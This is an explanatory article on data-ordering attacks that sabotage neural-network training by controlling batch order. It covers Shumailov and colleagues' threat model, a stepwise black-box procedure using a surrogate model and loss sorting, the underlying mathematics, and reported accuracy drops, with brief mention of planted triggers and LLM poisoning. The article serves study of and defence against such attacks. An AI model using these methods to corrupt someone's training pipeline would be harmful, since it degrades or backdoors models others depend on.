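# Data-ordering attacks on stochastic gradient descent

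## What a data-ordering attack is

A data-ordering attack sabotages the training of a neural network by controlling the order or grouping of the training examples, without changing any example or label. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea and tested it on small image and text classifiers. Changing the order alone often lowered a classifier's accuracy, and an attacker who could also repeat and omit examples was able to plant a hidden response to a chosen visual pattern.

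The attack interferes with shuffling, a step that most training code performs without comment.

### Training by small random steps

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called its parameters and written together as θ. An image classifier, for example, takes in pixels and returns a score for each possible label. The loss measures how badly the network does on an example. It is close to zero when the right label gets a high score and large when a wrong label does. Training means adjusting θ until the average loss over the training set is low.

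The training program uses the gradient to determine which way to adjust each parameter. The gradient has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. If every parameter moves in the direction opposite to the sign of its entry, the loss falls, provided the move is small enough. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the move.

Computing the gradient over the whole training set before every move is slow. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small group of examples instead, called a batch. Shumailov and colleagues used batches of 32, 64 and 128. The update for batch number *k* is

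$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla L_k(\theta_k)$$

where $L_k$ is the average loss over the examples in that batch and $\nabla L_k$ is its gradient. One pass through the training set is an epoch, so 50,000 images in batches of 50 make 1,000 updates per epoch. Popular refinements change the size and direction of the step (momentum, for instance, carries over part of the previous one), but they still get their information one batch at a time.

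Before each epoch the program normally puts the examples in a fresh random order and cuts the list into batches. There is a mathematical reason for this. If the data make *N* batches and each is equally likely to come next, the expected gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla L_i(\theta)] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla L_i(\theta) = \nabla L(\theta)$$

which is the gradient over the full training set. Take a network with a single parameter and four batches whose gradients are 5, −3, 1 and 1. The full gradient is their average, 1. The batch with gradient −3 pushes the parameter the wrong way, and the batch with gradient 5 pushes it five times too hard, yet a fair draw among the four is right on average.

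The equation describes a fresh random draw at every step. A program that shuffles the data once and works down the list has only one batch left at the end of the epoch, so the last step involves no random choice. Practitioners treat this as close enough. LeDoux (2026), in the independent preprint *The Order Is The Message*, traces the habit of shuffling to classical statistics, where random order makes convergence proofs tractable. He says researchers showed that shuffling is sufficient for learning, but never that it is the best choice.

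The guarantee depends on nobody having picked the order for its effect, and Shumailov and colleagues point out that engineers rarely test or enforce this. An attacker who controls only the order still has to deliver all four batches in the example above, and at any fixed θ their gradients add up to the same total in every order. The order can do damage only because θ changes after each batch and the next gradient depends on its new value.

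### Reordering, reshuffling and replacement

Shumailov and colleagues divide the attack into three variants. Suppose a training set has eight examples, numbered 1 to 8, and the program has shuffled them into four batches of two.

| Delivery | First batch | Second batch | Third batch | Fourth batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest shuffle | 3, 7 | 1, 5 | 8, 2 | 6, 4 |
| Batch reordering | 6, 4 | 3, 7 | 8, 2 | 1, 5 |
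| Batch reshuffling | 3, 1 | 8, 6 | 7, 5 | 2, 4 |
| Batch replacement | 3, 7 | 3, 5 | 8, 3 | 6, 7 |

Batch reordering changes the order of the batches but not their contents, so examples in the same batch stay together. Batch reshuffling changes which examples share a batch, but each example still appears exactly once per epoch. In batch replacement, the attacker builds batches from genuine examples but may repeat some and leave out others.

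In Shumailov and colleagues' reshuffling algorithm, the attacker pools all the individual examples, sorts the pool, and cuts new batches from it. Their description of reshuffling as changing the order of data points inside batches can mislead, because reordering the points within a fixed batch would have no effect. The batch loss is an average, so the pair 3, 7 produces the same update as 7, 3.

The variants differ in how many sequences the attacker can choose from. Reordering four fixed batches allows 24 sequences, and reshuffling eight examples into a sequence of four pairs allows 2,520. If examples can also be repeated or omitted, each of the four places can hold any of 36 pairs, which allows about 1.7 million sequences. A reordering attacker must use randomly assembled batches, most of which will be representative mixtures of the data, while a reshuffling attacker can construct unrepresentative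 ones, such as a batch containing only pictures of cats.

Replacement goes further than either, and it is not pure reordering. In the bottom row of the table example 3 counts three times, example 7 twice, and examples 1, 2 and 4 never. Writing $\ell_i$ for the loss on example *i*, the network is now training to reduce

$$\tfrac{1}{8}\left(3\ell_3 + 2\ell_7 + \ell_5 + \ell_6 + \ell_8\right)$$

in place of the plain average over all eight. That is a different objective. Shuffling those eight slots again would not bring the missing examples back.

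Shumailov and colleagues nonetheless mark all three variants as leaving the dataset unchanged. The files on disk are unchanged, but it is a stretch to say the same of the data the network trained on. This matters because their planted triggers rely on replacement. Their abstract describes attacks that "only change the order in which data are supplied to the model", which fits reordering and reshuffling but not really the triggers.

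The term "order-only attack" is best reserved for cases where every epoch still contains each example exactly once. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Let the Neurons Die*. Their order-only attacker chooses up to 100 of the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to go first. The rest follow, and all 60,000 keep their original labels.

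### What the attacker knows and wants

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker knows, can do and wants. In the model of Shumailov and colleagues, the attacker sits somewhere between the stored data and the network and controls the batching. The attacker does not add noise to the images, change labels, or touch the network's design or parameters.

A white-box attacker can compute the target network's losses directly, while a black-box attacker has no access to the network and has to estimate its losses another way. Li and colleagues assume a white-box attacker who has access to the network's design, the loss function and the training data. They consider this realistic for a compromised training service or an insider who handles data preparation.

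The goals also come in two kinds. Shumailov and colleagues use "integrity attack" for one that stops the model from learning its task or makes it learn an extra one, and "availability attack" for one that slows training. They note that this departs from the usual sense of the words. Li and colleagues count a drop in test accuracy as an availability attack, whereas Shumailov and colleagues would count it as an integrity attack. Because the labels differ, comparing the papers means comparing the quantities they measured.

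The boldest part of the threat model is the black-box attacker, who according to Shumailov and colleagues has no access to the model and no prior knowledge of the training data. In their introduction, they make the stronger claim that the attacks need "no underlying model access or knowledge of the dataset". The appendix to their preprint describes the procedure in enough detail to check how far that is true.

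1. During the first epoch the attacker lets the honest batches through. Meanwhile the attacker stores a copy of everything that passes and trains a surrogate model, a separate network of the attacker's own, on the same stream.
2. When examples begin to repeat, the attacker knows that the collection is complete.
3. Before each later epoch, the attacker runs every stored example (or batch) through the surrogate, notes the loss and sorts the collection by it.
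4. The training program goes on requesting batches as usual. The attacker fetches each honest batch, throws it away, and hands over one from the sorted collection.

By the time the first hostile batch arrives, the attacker has a full copy of the training set, including the labels needed to compute these losses. The phrase "no prior knowledge" is therefore correct only in the sense that the attacker can start without this knowledge and gain it during training. The attacker also has to store the data, carry out a second training run alongside the real one, and learn enough about the task to train a working classifier.

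The procedure also needs at least two epochs, because a run that passes through its data only once would end before the attack started. An attacker who could read ahead in storage would avoid this limit, but would then have the data in advance.

Training programs for image classifiers usually crop and rotate each picture at random, differently in every epoch. An attacker who replays stored copies keeps the same random changes in every epoch, so the attack alters slightly more than the order of the data. Shumailov and colleagues ran separate experiments in which the attacker collected the data afresh every epoch, and the results differed enough to affect how their accuracy figures should be read.

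The claim about the model is much better supported. The surrogates were weaker than the targets and different in design. LeNet-5, a small, old image network, stood in for the much deeper ResNet-18, and for news articles a one-layer network stood in for a three-layer one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the black-box reshuffling attack did about as well as the white-box one, so the attacker can succeed while knowing little about the target network.

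The attacker needs a privileged position in the pipeline, but some attackers can affect only the order of the data. This was the reply to a reader's comment under *Manipulating a machine-learning method by feeding it doctored training data* (2023), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. For example, an attacker might fix the seed of the random number generator by slipping a harmless-looking line into a software update. The reader had raised nearly the objection that someone who can replace honest batches could presumably substitute doctored ones, and so would have no need to manipulate the order.

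That is a fair answer for the seed, but it does not help much with the black-box procedure above, where the attacker clearly could tamper with the data. There, the reason to change only the order has to be stealth. Every example that reaches the network is genuine, so a comparison with the original dataset would reveal no forgeries.

### Other ways of corrupting training

Ordinary data poisoning puts malicious records into the training set. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of how attackers might collude, defines it this way and treats the backdoor as a variant in which the malicious records carry a trigger, a pattern that later causes an output the attacker chose. An order-only attack differs because the victim can remove the malicious order by shuffling the data honestly just before training, which would leave poisoned records in place. Li and colleagues reflect this difference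 in their experiments, where the poisoning attacker adds synthetic images to a training set that the victim then shuffles.

A data-ordering attack changes neither the inputs nor the labels, whereas clean-label poisoning alters the inputs but keeps the labels correct. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) describes the standard clean-label method as injecting a trigger into examples of the target class without changing their labels. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning, covers versions in which the altered image looks ordinary.

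Order can also change how well ordinary poisoning works, which makes the distinction between poisoning and data-ordering attacks slightly less clear. In experiments that fine-tuned (further trained) the finished language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that poisoned examples worked best when spread evenly through the run and did very little when concentrated at the start. The harmful content still comes from the poisoned examples, and their position only affects how much of its influence remains at the end of training.

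Several other attacks leave the dataset alone and corrupt a different part of training:

- Initial weights. Training starts from random parameter values, and *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning* (2019) describes an attacker who alters these values to cut accuracy or lengthen training.
- Dropout. This technique switches off randomly chosen units of the network during training. In *Dropout Attacks* (2023) the attacker tampers with the code and picks the units deliberately.
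- Augmentation. This is the random cropping, rotating and recolouring of images mentioned above. Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Augmentation Backdoors*, hide a backdoor in the routine that does it, so the stored dataset starts out clean but the images that reach the network do not stay so.

Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, classify all of these, along with data ordering, as attacks on randomness. That grouping seems right, because in each case the attacker makes a choice that the training procedure is supposed to make at random.

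### Hard cases

Suppose an engineer keeps images in one folder per class, and the training program reads the folders in alphabetical order because shuffling was switched off by mistake. The network trains on all the aeroplanes, then all the birds. This can be as harmful as a deliberate attack. When Shumailov and colleagues tested how far a single bad epoch could set training back, their worst case used batches that each held only one class, roughly as in this example. The engineer's mistake is a fault rather than an attack because nobody chose the order for its effect. It would be an attack if an outsider who knew how the folders were arranged switched shuffling off on purpose, since sorting the files has no effect while shuffling stays on.

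Curriculum learning is harder to distinguish from a data-ordering attack, because the curriculum designer also chooses the order for its effect. The designer presents easy examples before difficult ones, hoping that the network learns faster or better. Shumailov and colleagues took their sorting rules from this literature, and one of the rules sorts from low loss to high loss, which is the same as easy to hard. Someone who saw only the order of the data could not always tell a curriculum from an attack.

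LeDoux gives a sharper example of how order can help or harm training. In a single preprint on one artificial arithmetic task, he trained networks on the same examples and changed only their order. Two fixed orders reached 99.5% test accuracy, while a third, which he designed to be adversarial, prevented learning altogether. Choosing the order of the data is therefore not an attack in itself, and the definition of an attack must specify whose goals the order serves. LeDoux also notes that many curricula change which examples the network receives, as well as when. A curriculum that withholds difficult examples for the first few epochs therefore resembles batch replacement, but is benign.

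Seed choice is the hardest case to classify. Computers shuffle data with a pseudorandom number generator (PRNG), an algorithm that turns a starting value, the seed, into a long series of random-looking numbers. The same seed always gives the same series. An attacker with a copy of the data could try thousands of seeds, keep one whose order produces the result they want, and put it into the victim's code. This fits the definition because the attacker chose the order for its effect on someone else's model, even though the generator works as designed and the order looks random.

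Picking the seed is often not a pure ordering attack. Prabhu and colleagues point out that whoever learns the seed can work out the initial weights and the dropout masks as well as the batch order. If one seed controls all three, picking it changes all three, and only a program with a separate generator for shuffling would isolate the effect of order. The seed-picking attacker must also choose before training begins and cannot sort the data again as the losses change, and in this respect is weaker than the attacker of Shumailov and colleagues. The blog commenter who proposed the trick did not run an experiment.

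Researchers do something similar to their own models when they train with twenty random seeds and keep the best result. This can make accuracy figures misleading, but the model's owner is making the choice. The owner can't avoid the influence of order by refusing to choose because, as LeDoux observes, every random shuffle has its own accidental effect on the trained network.

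## Why the order of examples changes the trained model

Order matters because each update changes the next gradient. A model with one parameter is enough to show this, and the arithmetic can be done by hand.

### A model with one parameter

Let the parameter θ start at 0. Half the training examples have the target +1 and half have the target −1. The loss on an example with target *t* is half the squared distance, ½(θ − *t*)², so the gradient is θ − *t*. With a learning rate of 0.1 and one example per batch, every update moves θ a tenth of the way towards the target:

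$$\theta \leftarrow 0.9\,\theta + 0.1\,t$$

The best value of θ is 0, where the average loss over all the examples is 0.5.

Suppose we now train on one example of each kind. If +1 comes first, θ goes to 0.1 and then to 0.09 − 0.1 = −0.01. If −1 comes first, θ ends at +0.01. The later example has slightly more influence because its update shrinks the earlier example's contribution by 10%.

Longer runs magnify the difference. A hundred +1 steps followed by a hundred −1 steps leave θ at −0.99995, where the average loss is 1, twice the minimum. The last update has a weight of 0.1 in the final value, the one before it 0.09, and earlier updates progressively less. The last 22 updates therefore carry 90% of the weight, while the first hundred together carry less than 0.01%.

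Random order rarely produces this result. If the program draws each example at random, θ varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.23 (the variance settles at η/(2 − η)). Randomly shuffling these same 200 examples gives a standard deviation of about 0.22. The sorted order therefore puts θ between four and five standard deviations from 0.

The attacker can produce such an order without knowing the targets by sorting the examples by loss. Suppose θ is a little below 0. The +1 examples have the higher loss, so an attacker who sorts from high to low delivers them first and the −1 examples last, and θ ends this epoch and every later one near −1. If the attacker sorts from low to high instead, θ ends the first epoch near +1, the next near −1, and keeps alternating. θ does not settle at 0 under either rule, although every epoch contains all 200 examples exactly once.

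### Grouping matters more than sequence

Suppose instead that every batch holds one example of each kind. The batch gradient is the average of θ − 1 and θ + 1, which is θ. A parameter that starts at 0 therefore never moves, whatever order the attacker puts the batches in. But if the attacker can regroup the same examples into fifty (+1, +1) batches followed by fifty (−1, −1) batches, the parameter ends the epoch at −0.99.

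Most real batches fall between these extremes. If 50,000 examples of the same two kinds are split into random batches of 32, some batches will by chance contain more of one kind than the other, and the average target of a batch will have a standard deviation of 1/√32, or about 0.18. Sorting these batches by average target, highest first, leaves θ at about −0.47. Regrouping the examples into new batches before sorting leaves it at −1. Under ordinary random shuffling, θ varies around the best value with a standard deviation of about 0.04. Reordering is therefore a real attack when there are many batches to choose from, but it can exploit only the accidental imbalances in those batches.

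*Learning to Shuffle* (Nguyen, Phan and Kalagnanam, 2026) shows that, for batches of equal size, the variance of the individual gradients is the sum of the variance within batches and the variance between batches. Averaging the gradients in each batch removes the within-batch variance from the updates. If every batch contains one example of each kind, all the variance is within batches and the attacker has no differences between batches to sort by, whereas if every batch contains two examples of the same kind, all the variance is between batches. Reshuffling examples by loss moves variance from within batches to between them, which an attacker who can only reorder whole batches cannot do. The paper uses the decomposition to design groupings that make training smoother.

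### The first term that depends on order

The same reasoning works for a network with many parameters, at least when the steps are small. Over an epoch of *N* batches the updates add up to

$$\theta_{N+1} = \theta_1 - \eta\sum_{k=1}^{N}\nabla L_k(\theta_k)$$

Each gradient in this sum is taken at a different point. To compare orders, it helps to express them all in terms of the starting point θ₁. Write $g_k$ for the gradient of batch *k* at θ₁ and $H_k$ for its curvature there, meaning the rate at which that gradient changes as the parameters move (a matrix, called the Hessian, when there are many parameters). For a short move,

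$$\nabla L_k(\theta_k) \approx g_k + H_k(\theta_k - \theta_1), \qquad \theta_k - \theta_1 \approx -\eta\sum_{j<k} g_j$$

The second approximation adds up the earlier steps. Substituting both into the sum gives

$$\theta_{N+1} = \theta_1 - \eta\sum_{k=1}^{N} g_k + \eta^2\sum_{k=1}^{N}\sum_{j<k} H_k\,g_j + O(N^3\eta^3)$$

Shumailov and colleagues base their explanation of the attack on this expansion, which they took from *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Dherin and colleagues, 2021). The first sum is the same in every order, but the double sum depends on the order because it runs over pairs in which batch *j* came before batch *k*. Each pair contributes the change that the earlier step made to the later gradient.

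Swapping two neighbouring batches, A and B, changes only one pair. Delivering A first rather than B shifts the result by

$$\eta^2\,(H_B\,g_A - H_A\,g_B)$$

In the one-parameter example, every curvature is 1 and the two gradients at 0 are −1 and +1, so the shift is 0.01 × (−1 − 1) = −0.02, exactly the gap between −0.01 and +0.01. If both losses were straight lines, each gradient would be constant and order would have no effect. One curved loss is enough for order to matter. Nguyen and colleagues pair a parabola, ½*ax*², with a straight line, *bx*, and find that swapping them moves the result by η²*ab*.

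Under an honest shuffle, the double sum is on average half the sum over all pairs of batches, regardless of which came first. Smith and colleagues explain that in an order and its reverse together, each batch comes before every other batch exactly once. They show that this average acts like a mild penalty on large batch gradients, and in their experiments adding such a penalty deliberately could raise test accuracy when the learning rate was small. The attacker controls the departure from this average, and reversing any order pushes the parameters equally far in the opposite direction.

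### Where the expansion stops working

The error term, $O(N^3\eta^3)$, is negligible only if the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, and by the typical curvature, is well below 1. The one-parameter example shows how badly the formula can go wrong otherwise. For a hundred +1 steps and then a hundred −1 steps, the first sum is zero and the double sum is −10,000, so the formula predicts a final value of −10,000η². The exact answer is easy to compute:

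| Learning rate | Steps × learning rate | Predicted θ | Actual θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2 | −0.01 | −0.009 |
| 0.01 | 2 | −1 | −0.40 |
| 0.1 | 20 | −100 | −1.00 |

In the last row the prediction is a hundred times too large. The symmetry between an order and its reverse also breaks down. According to the expansion, an epoch in one order followed by an epoch in the reverse order should leave θ at 0. With one example of each kind, θ ends close to that, at 0.002, but with a hundred of each at a learning rate of 0.1, the reversed epoch moves θ from −1 to +1.

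Real training is further outside the safe range than this. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an epoch with batches of 32 takes 1,563 steps. At a learning rate of 0.1, steps × learning rate is about 156, even before multiplying by curvature. Smith and colleagues call the assumption that this product is small "an extreme approximation". Beneventano (2023), in *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement*, separates two conditions behind the expansion: steps × learning rate × gradient must be small, and so must steps × learning rate × curvature. He keeps the first but describes the second as often unrealistic for neural networks, because curvature tends to grow during training until it is about 1/(learning rate). The second product is then roughly the number of steps, so the condition fails almost immediately.

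Another mismatch is that the expansion describes plain SGD, while Shumailov and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 target with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter using a running record of past gradients. In Adam, earlier batches affect later updates through that record as well as through curvature, and the formula leaves out the record's effect.

The expansion is good evidence that order matters, and it helps explain why a small learning rate weakens the effect. It doesn't predict how much accuracy an attacker will destroy. Nguyen and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far apart training runs with any two orders can end after one epoch, but the bound doesn't predict the damage either. With the 200 examples above and a learning rate of 0.1, it is nearly 17,000, although θ always stays between −1 and +1.

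Their experiments are more informative about the learning rate. They compared a fixed order, reused in every epoch, with a fresh shuffle each epoch. On a9a, a standard classification benchmark, logistic regression at a constant learning rate reached a training loss of 0.386 with the fixed order and 0.358 with fresh shuffles. When the learning rate shrank during training, the two losses were within about 0.001 of each other. For a small neural network trained with Adam on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, shrinking the learning rate did not close the gap. The fixed-order loss was 0.039 at a constant rate and 0.046 at a shrinking one, against roughly 0.022 to 0.023 for fresh shuffles. Nobody chose these fixed orders to do harm, so the gaps show how much an arbitrary order can raise the loss, not how much a hostile one can.

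### Biased batches

Shumailov and colleagues give a second argument, which does not depend on the expansion. They consider how much progress a single step makes when the batch is a biased sample of the data.

Assume that the gradient of the full loss changes by at most *c* times the distance moved. Then a step along the gradient of batch $i_k$ satisfies

$$L(\theta_{k+1}) \le L(\theta_k) - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_k)\cdot\nabla L_{i_k}(\theta_k) + \frac{c\,\eta^2}{2}\,\|\nabla L_{i_k}(\theta_k)\|^2$$

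The middle term is the progress. It is large if the batch gradient points the same way as the full gradient, and it turns into a loss if they point in opposite directions. With fair sampling the batch gradient equals the full gradient on average. With hostile sampling there is a bias, $b_k$, defined as the expected batch gradient minus the full gradient. Adding up *t* steps and rearranging gives

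$$\min_{k\le t}\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla L(\theta_k)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{L(\theta_1)-L^*}{\eta\,t} + \frac{c\,\eta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla L_{i_k}(\theta_k)\|^2 - \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla L(\theta_k)\cdot b_k\right]$$

where *L*\* is the lowest possible loss and the last two terms are averages over the steps. The left side measures how close training has come to a flat point, where there is nothing left to improve. More steps shrink the first term on the right and a lower learning rate shrinks the second. Neither directly shrinks the third, and that is the attacker's opening. The attacker should pick batches whose gradients err in the direction opposite to the full gradient, which makes the third term positive.

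At θ = 0.5 in the one-parameter example, the full gradient is 0.5. A +1 example has a gradient of −0.5, so its bias is −1, and a step on that example moves θ away from the minimum.

In this example, the bias is −1 for every +1 example and +1 for every −1 example, so the biases cancel over an epoch whatever order the attacker chooses. This constraint on an order-only attacker does not appear in the formula. The attacker can still do damage through timing, by delivering the +1 examples while θ is climbing above 0 and most of the −1 examples while it is falling below, so that the bias usually points against the full gradient. Over the sorted epoch of 200 steps, the formula's third term averages 0.85.

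The bound limits only the smallest gradient met anywhere in the run, which is zero in the sorted epoch because θ starts at 0. The same derivation also limits the average squared gradient, which is more useful here. In this toy case that limit happens to be nearly exact, at 0.86 compared with a true average of 0.83. Raising an upper limit does not prove that training gets worse, but an attacker can still use the argument to decide what kind of batch to look for.

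### Sorting from high to low

In an appendix, Shumailov and colleagues return to the expansion and ask when sorting is certain to increase its order-dependent term. Their Theorem 1 covers a simplified case with these assumptions:

- The model has one parameter, and the steps are small enough for the expansion to hold.
- The batch gradients are independent draws from one distribution with a positive mean μ and a standard deviation σ.
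- The curvature of every batch lies between two positive numbers, *m* and *M*.

The attacker sorts the batches by gradient, largest first. Because μ is positive, the main part of the update moves the parameter down. The order-dependent term is positive and pushes the parameter back up, so the larger this term is, the less progress training makes in the epoch.

The order-dependent term is a sum over pairs, and each pair contributes the earlier gradient multiplied by the later curvature. In random order the earlier gradient averages μ, so the average contribution of a pair is at most μ*M*. In sorted order the earlier gradient is always the larger of the two. The larger of two random draws exceeds the mean by *K*σ on average, where σ is the standard deviation and *K* is 1/√π, about 0.56, for a normal distribution. The average contribution of a sorted pair is therefore at least (μ + *K*σ)*m*.

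Sorting is certain to increase the term if the lowest value for sorted pairs is at least the highest value for random ones:

$$(\mu + K\sigma)\,m \ge \mu M \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{\sigma}{\mu} \ge \frac{1}{K}\left(\frac{M}{m}-1\right)$$

The theorem as printed has *K* multiplying the bracket instead of dividing it. That disagrees with an inequality in the middle of its own proof and with the special case for normal gradients given after the proof, both of which match the condition above. For normal gradients the correct condition is

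$$\frac{\sigma}{\mu} \ge \sqrt{\pi}\left(\frac{M}{m}-1\right)$$

If the largest curvature is 1.5 times the smallest, σ/μ must be at least 0.89. The printed version would give 0.28, which makes the attack look easier to guarantee than it is. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so sorting may still increase the term when it fails. If every batch has the same curvature, the right side is zero and any spread in the gradients is enough.

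Averaging *B* randomly chosen examples leaves μ unchanged but divides σ by √*B*. For σ/μ to reach 0.89, the gradients of single examples need a standard deviation of about 5 times their mean with batches of 32, and about 10 times with batches of 128. Shumailov and colleagues justify assuming a normal distribution on the grounds that batches are large, but the averaging that makes the gradients normal also makes the condition harder to meet. They use this effect to explain why reordering does less harm than reshuffling, which their neural-network experiments confirm. Reshuffling avoids the problem because neighbours in a sorted list of single examples have similar gradients, so averaging them removes little of the spread.

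The condition also becomes easier to meet as training goes on. Near a minimum, the mean gradient approaches zero while the gradients of individual examples still differ, so σ/μ grows. This suggests that sorting should be better at keeping a nearly trained model from converging than at hindering a new one, whose gradients still share a strong common direction.

It is doubtful how much of this carries over to neural networks. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that an attacker "can break learning by appropriately changing the order of data", but the theorem proves only that one correction term increases, in a setting where that term is small compared with the main update. The theorem also requires positive curvature throughout, whereas the loss of a neural network curves downwards in some directions.

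The real attack also differs from the theorem in what it sorts by. The theorem sorts examples by gradient, including its sign, whereas the attack sorts them by loss because gradients take a lot of computation. In the conference version of their paper, Shumailov and colleagues defend this by arguing that a large loss usually goes with a large gradient in real models, but they concede that this "may not hold for all loss landscapes". Even where it does hold, loss indicates the size of a gradient and not its direction. In the one-parameter example, both kinds of training example have a loss of 0.5 at θ = 0 but pull θ in opposite directions. The theorem also favours one direction of sorting, while both directions did similar damage in the image experiments.

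### Fitting a straight line

Shumailov and colleagues tried the attack on one of the simplest models in common use to test whether the problem is specific to neural networks. They generated points from the line *y* = 2*x* + 17, added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and trained a two-parameter model to recover the line's slope and intercept.

Training reached the best fit with random sampling, but when single examples were sorted by their error, the two parameters kept oscillating around their best values. Raising the learning rate tenfold, from 0.000005 to 0.00005, made the intercept oscillate much more widely. The model was fitting the most recent points, just as θ follows the last twenty or so targets in the one-parameter example.

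They then used batches of four and changed only the order of the batches. This dampened the oscillations, and the model converged to the best fit. Averaging four random examples only halves the spread between batches, so some oscillation should remain at a fixed learning rate, though perhaps too small to matter.

The regression has a single minimum and far more data than parameters, so the failure can't come from the excess capacity or complicated loss surface of a neural network. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the optimisation process. That seems right when the model trains on sorted examples one at a time at a fixed learning rate, but the experiment shows that small changes to the training set-up can remove most of the effect.

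### Limits on what a bad order can do

Theorists have studied the worst possible orders for reasons unrelated to security, and some of their results limit what an attacker can achieve. These results mostly concern convex losses, which are bowl-shaped and have no local minima that aren't also global minima.

With random order, the learning rate can be fairly large. *Random Reshuffling Dominates Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that for smooth convex losses, shuffling in every epoch converges at least as fast as drawing each batch independently, up to constant factors, at any learning rate up to about one sixth of the inverse of the curvature. Guarantees that hold for every order need much smaller steps. Kim, Cha and Yun (2025), in *Incremental Gradient Descent with Small Epoch Counts is Surprisingly Slow*, explain that the standard proofs keep the parameters from moving far within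 an epoch, which requires dividing the learning rate by roughly the number of batches. For the 200 single examples above, this lowers the permitted rate from about 0.17 to about 0.005. A rate of 0.1 is safe under honest shuffling but, as the sorted epoch showed, gives no protection against a hostile order.

If the victim uses such small steps and trains for long enough, an order-only attacker can delay the victim from reaching the right model but not prevent it. Kim and colleagues' bound applies when the overall loss is strongly convex (curving upwards by at least some minimum amount everywhere), each batch loss is convex, and the number of epochs exceeds the condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Whatever order the attacker chooses in each epoch, the excess loss falls as the inverse square of the number of epochs. Random reshuffling has the same rate, but its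 excess loss is smaller by a factor equal to the number of batches. With 1,563 batches, the worst order would thus need about 40 times as many epochs (the square root of 1,563) to reach the same loss.

Most neural networks do not meet the conditions for this guarantee. Kim and colleagues point out that networks typically have large condition numbers and train for comparatively few epochs, especially large language models. For that range, they construct a two-parameter problem, in which some of the batch losses are not convex, where a fixed order does exponentially worse as the number of epochs falls further below the condition number. In their experiments on this problem, the error rose sharply under the fixed order, while other ways of choosing the order stayed robust.

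Batch replacement escapes these limits altogether, because the bounds for arbitrary orders assume that every example appears exactly once per epoch.

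## Lowering accuracy by sorting data by loss

In the most direct version of the attack, the attacker sorts the training data by loss before every epoch. Shumailov and colleagues did this throughout training on three classification tasks. When they sorted individual examples, the image classifiers stopped learning. When they sorted whole batches, a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy fell by about 12 points, although most of that drop was probably not caused by the order.

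### Four sorting rules

From the second epoch on, the attacker uses the surrogate model to compute a loss for every stored item. An item is a single example in a reshuffling attack and a whole batch in a reordering attack. A batch's loss is the average over its examples.

The attacker scores the items once per epoch, so the ranking becomes outdated as the epoch proceeds. The surrogate trains on every batch that the attacker sends to the target, which should help keep its losses close to the target's.

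Shumailov and colleagues tried four rules for turning the ranking into a sequence. Two of them sort from low loss to high or from high to low. "Oscillation inward" takes items alternately from the two ends of the sorted list and works towards the middle, while "oscillation outward" starts in the middle and works towards the ends. For eight examples with losses from 0.1 to 0.8 and one example per batch, their algorithm produces these sequences:

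| Rule | Losses in order of delivery |
|---|---|
| Low to high | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 |
| High to low | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Oscillation inward | 0.8, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2, 0.6, 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 |
| Oscillation outward | 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.3, 0.7, 0.2, 0.8, 0.1 |

With larger batches, the loss oscillates between batches, not within them. If each batch holds two examples, oscillation inward delivers examples with losses of 0.7 and 0.8, then 0.1 and 0.2, then 0.5 and 0.6, then 0.3 and 0.4. Every rule fills each batch with examples of similar loss, and the rules differ only in the order of the batches.

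The orderings also differ in which examples come at the end of the epoch, when updates have the most influence on the final parameters. Sorting from low to high loss ends on the hardest examples, and sorting from high to low ends on the easiest. Oscillation outward ends on a mix of the easiest and hardest. Oscillation inward ends on examples of medium difficulty, so one would expect it to do the least harm.

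### Accuracy after full training

For CIFAR-10, Shumailov and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 as the target for 100 epochs and used LeNet-5 as the surrogate. For CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in 100 classes, they trained the larger ResNet-50 for 200 epochs and used MobileNet, a compact network designed for phones, as the surrogate. The third dataset, AGNews, contains news articles in four categories. For it, they trained a target for 50 epochs that averages an article's word vectors and passes the result through three layers.

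The table gives their test accuracies in per cent. The CIFAR-10 figures are for batches of 32.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5 | 75.6 | 90.9 |
| Reshuffling, low to high | 30.1 | 20.5 | 59.3 |
| Reshuffling, high to low | 31.0 | 21.2 | 56.5 |
| Reshuffling, oscillation inward | 28.9 | 31.4 | 89.2 |
| Reshuffling, oscillation outward | 26.1 | 18.0 | 65.9 |
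| Reordering, low to high | 79.1 | 54.0 | 90.4 |
| Reordering, high to low | 79.7 | 51.5 | 91.8 |
| Reordering, oscillation inward | 78.2 | 51.8 | 91.1 |
| Reordering, oscillation outward | 78.7 | 53.1 | 90.9 |

Reordering cost 11 to 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 22 to 24 on CIFAR-100, which is more than the "zero to 15%" that Shumailov and colleagues give in their text. On AGNews it did almost nothing. The accuracies there moved by between −0.5 and +0.9 points. (Two of the printed AGNews differences don't match the accuracies beside them. Oscillation inward gained 0.2 points and not 0.93, and high to low gained 0.9 and not 0.05.)

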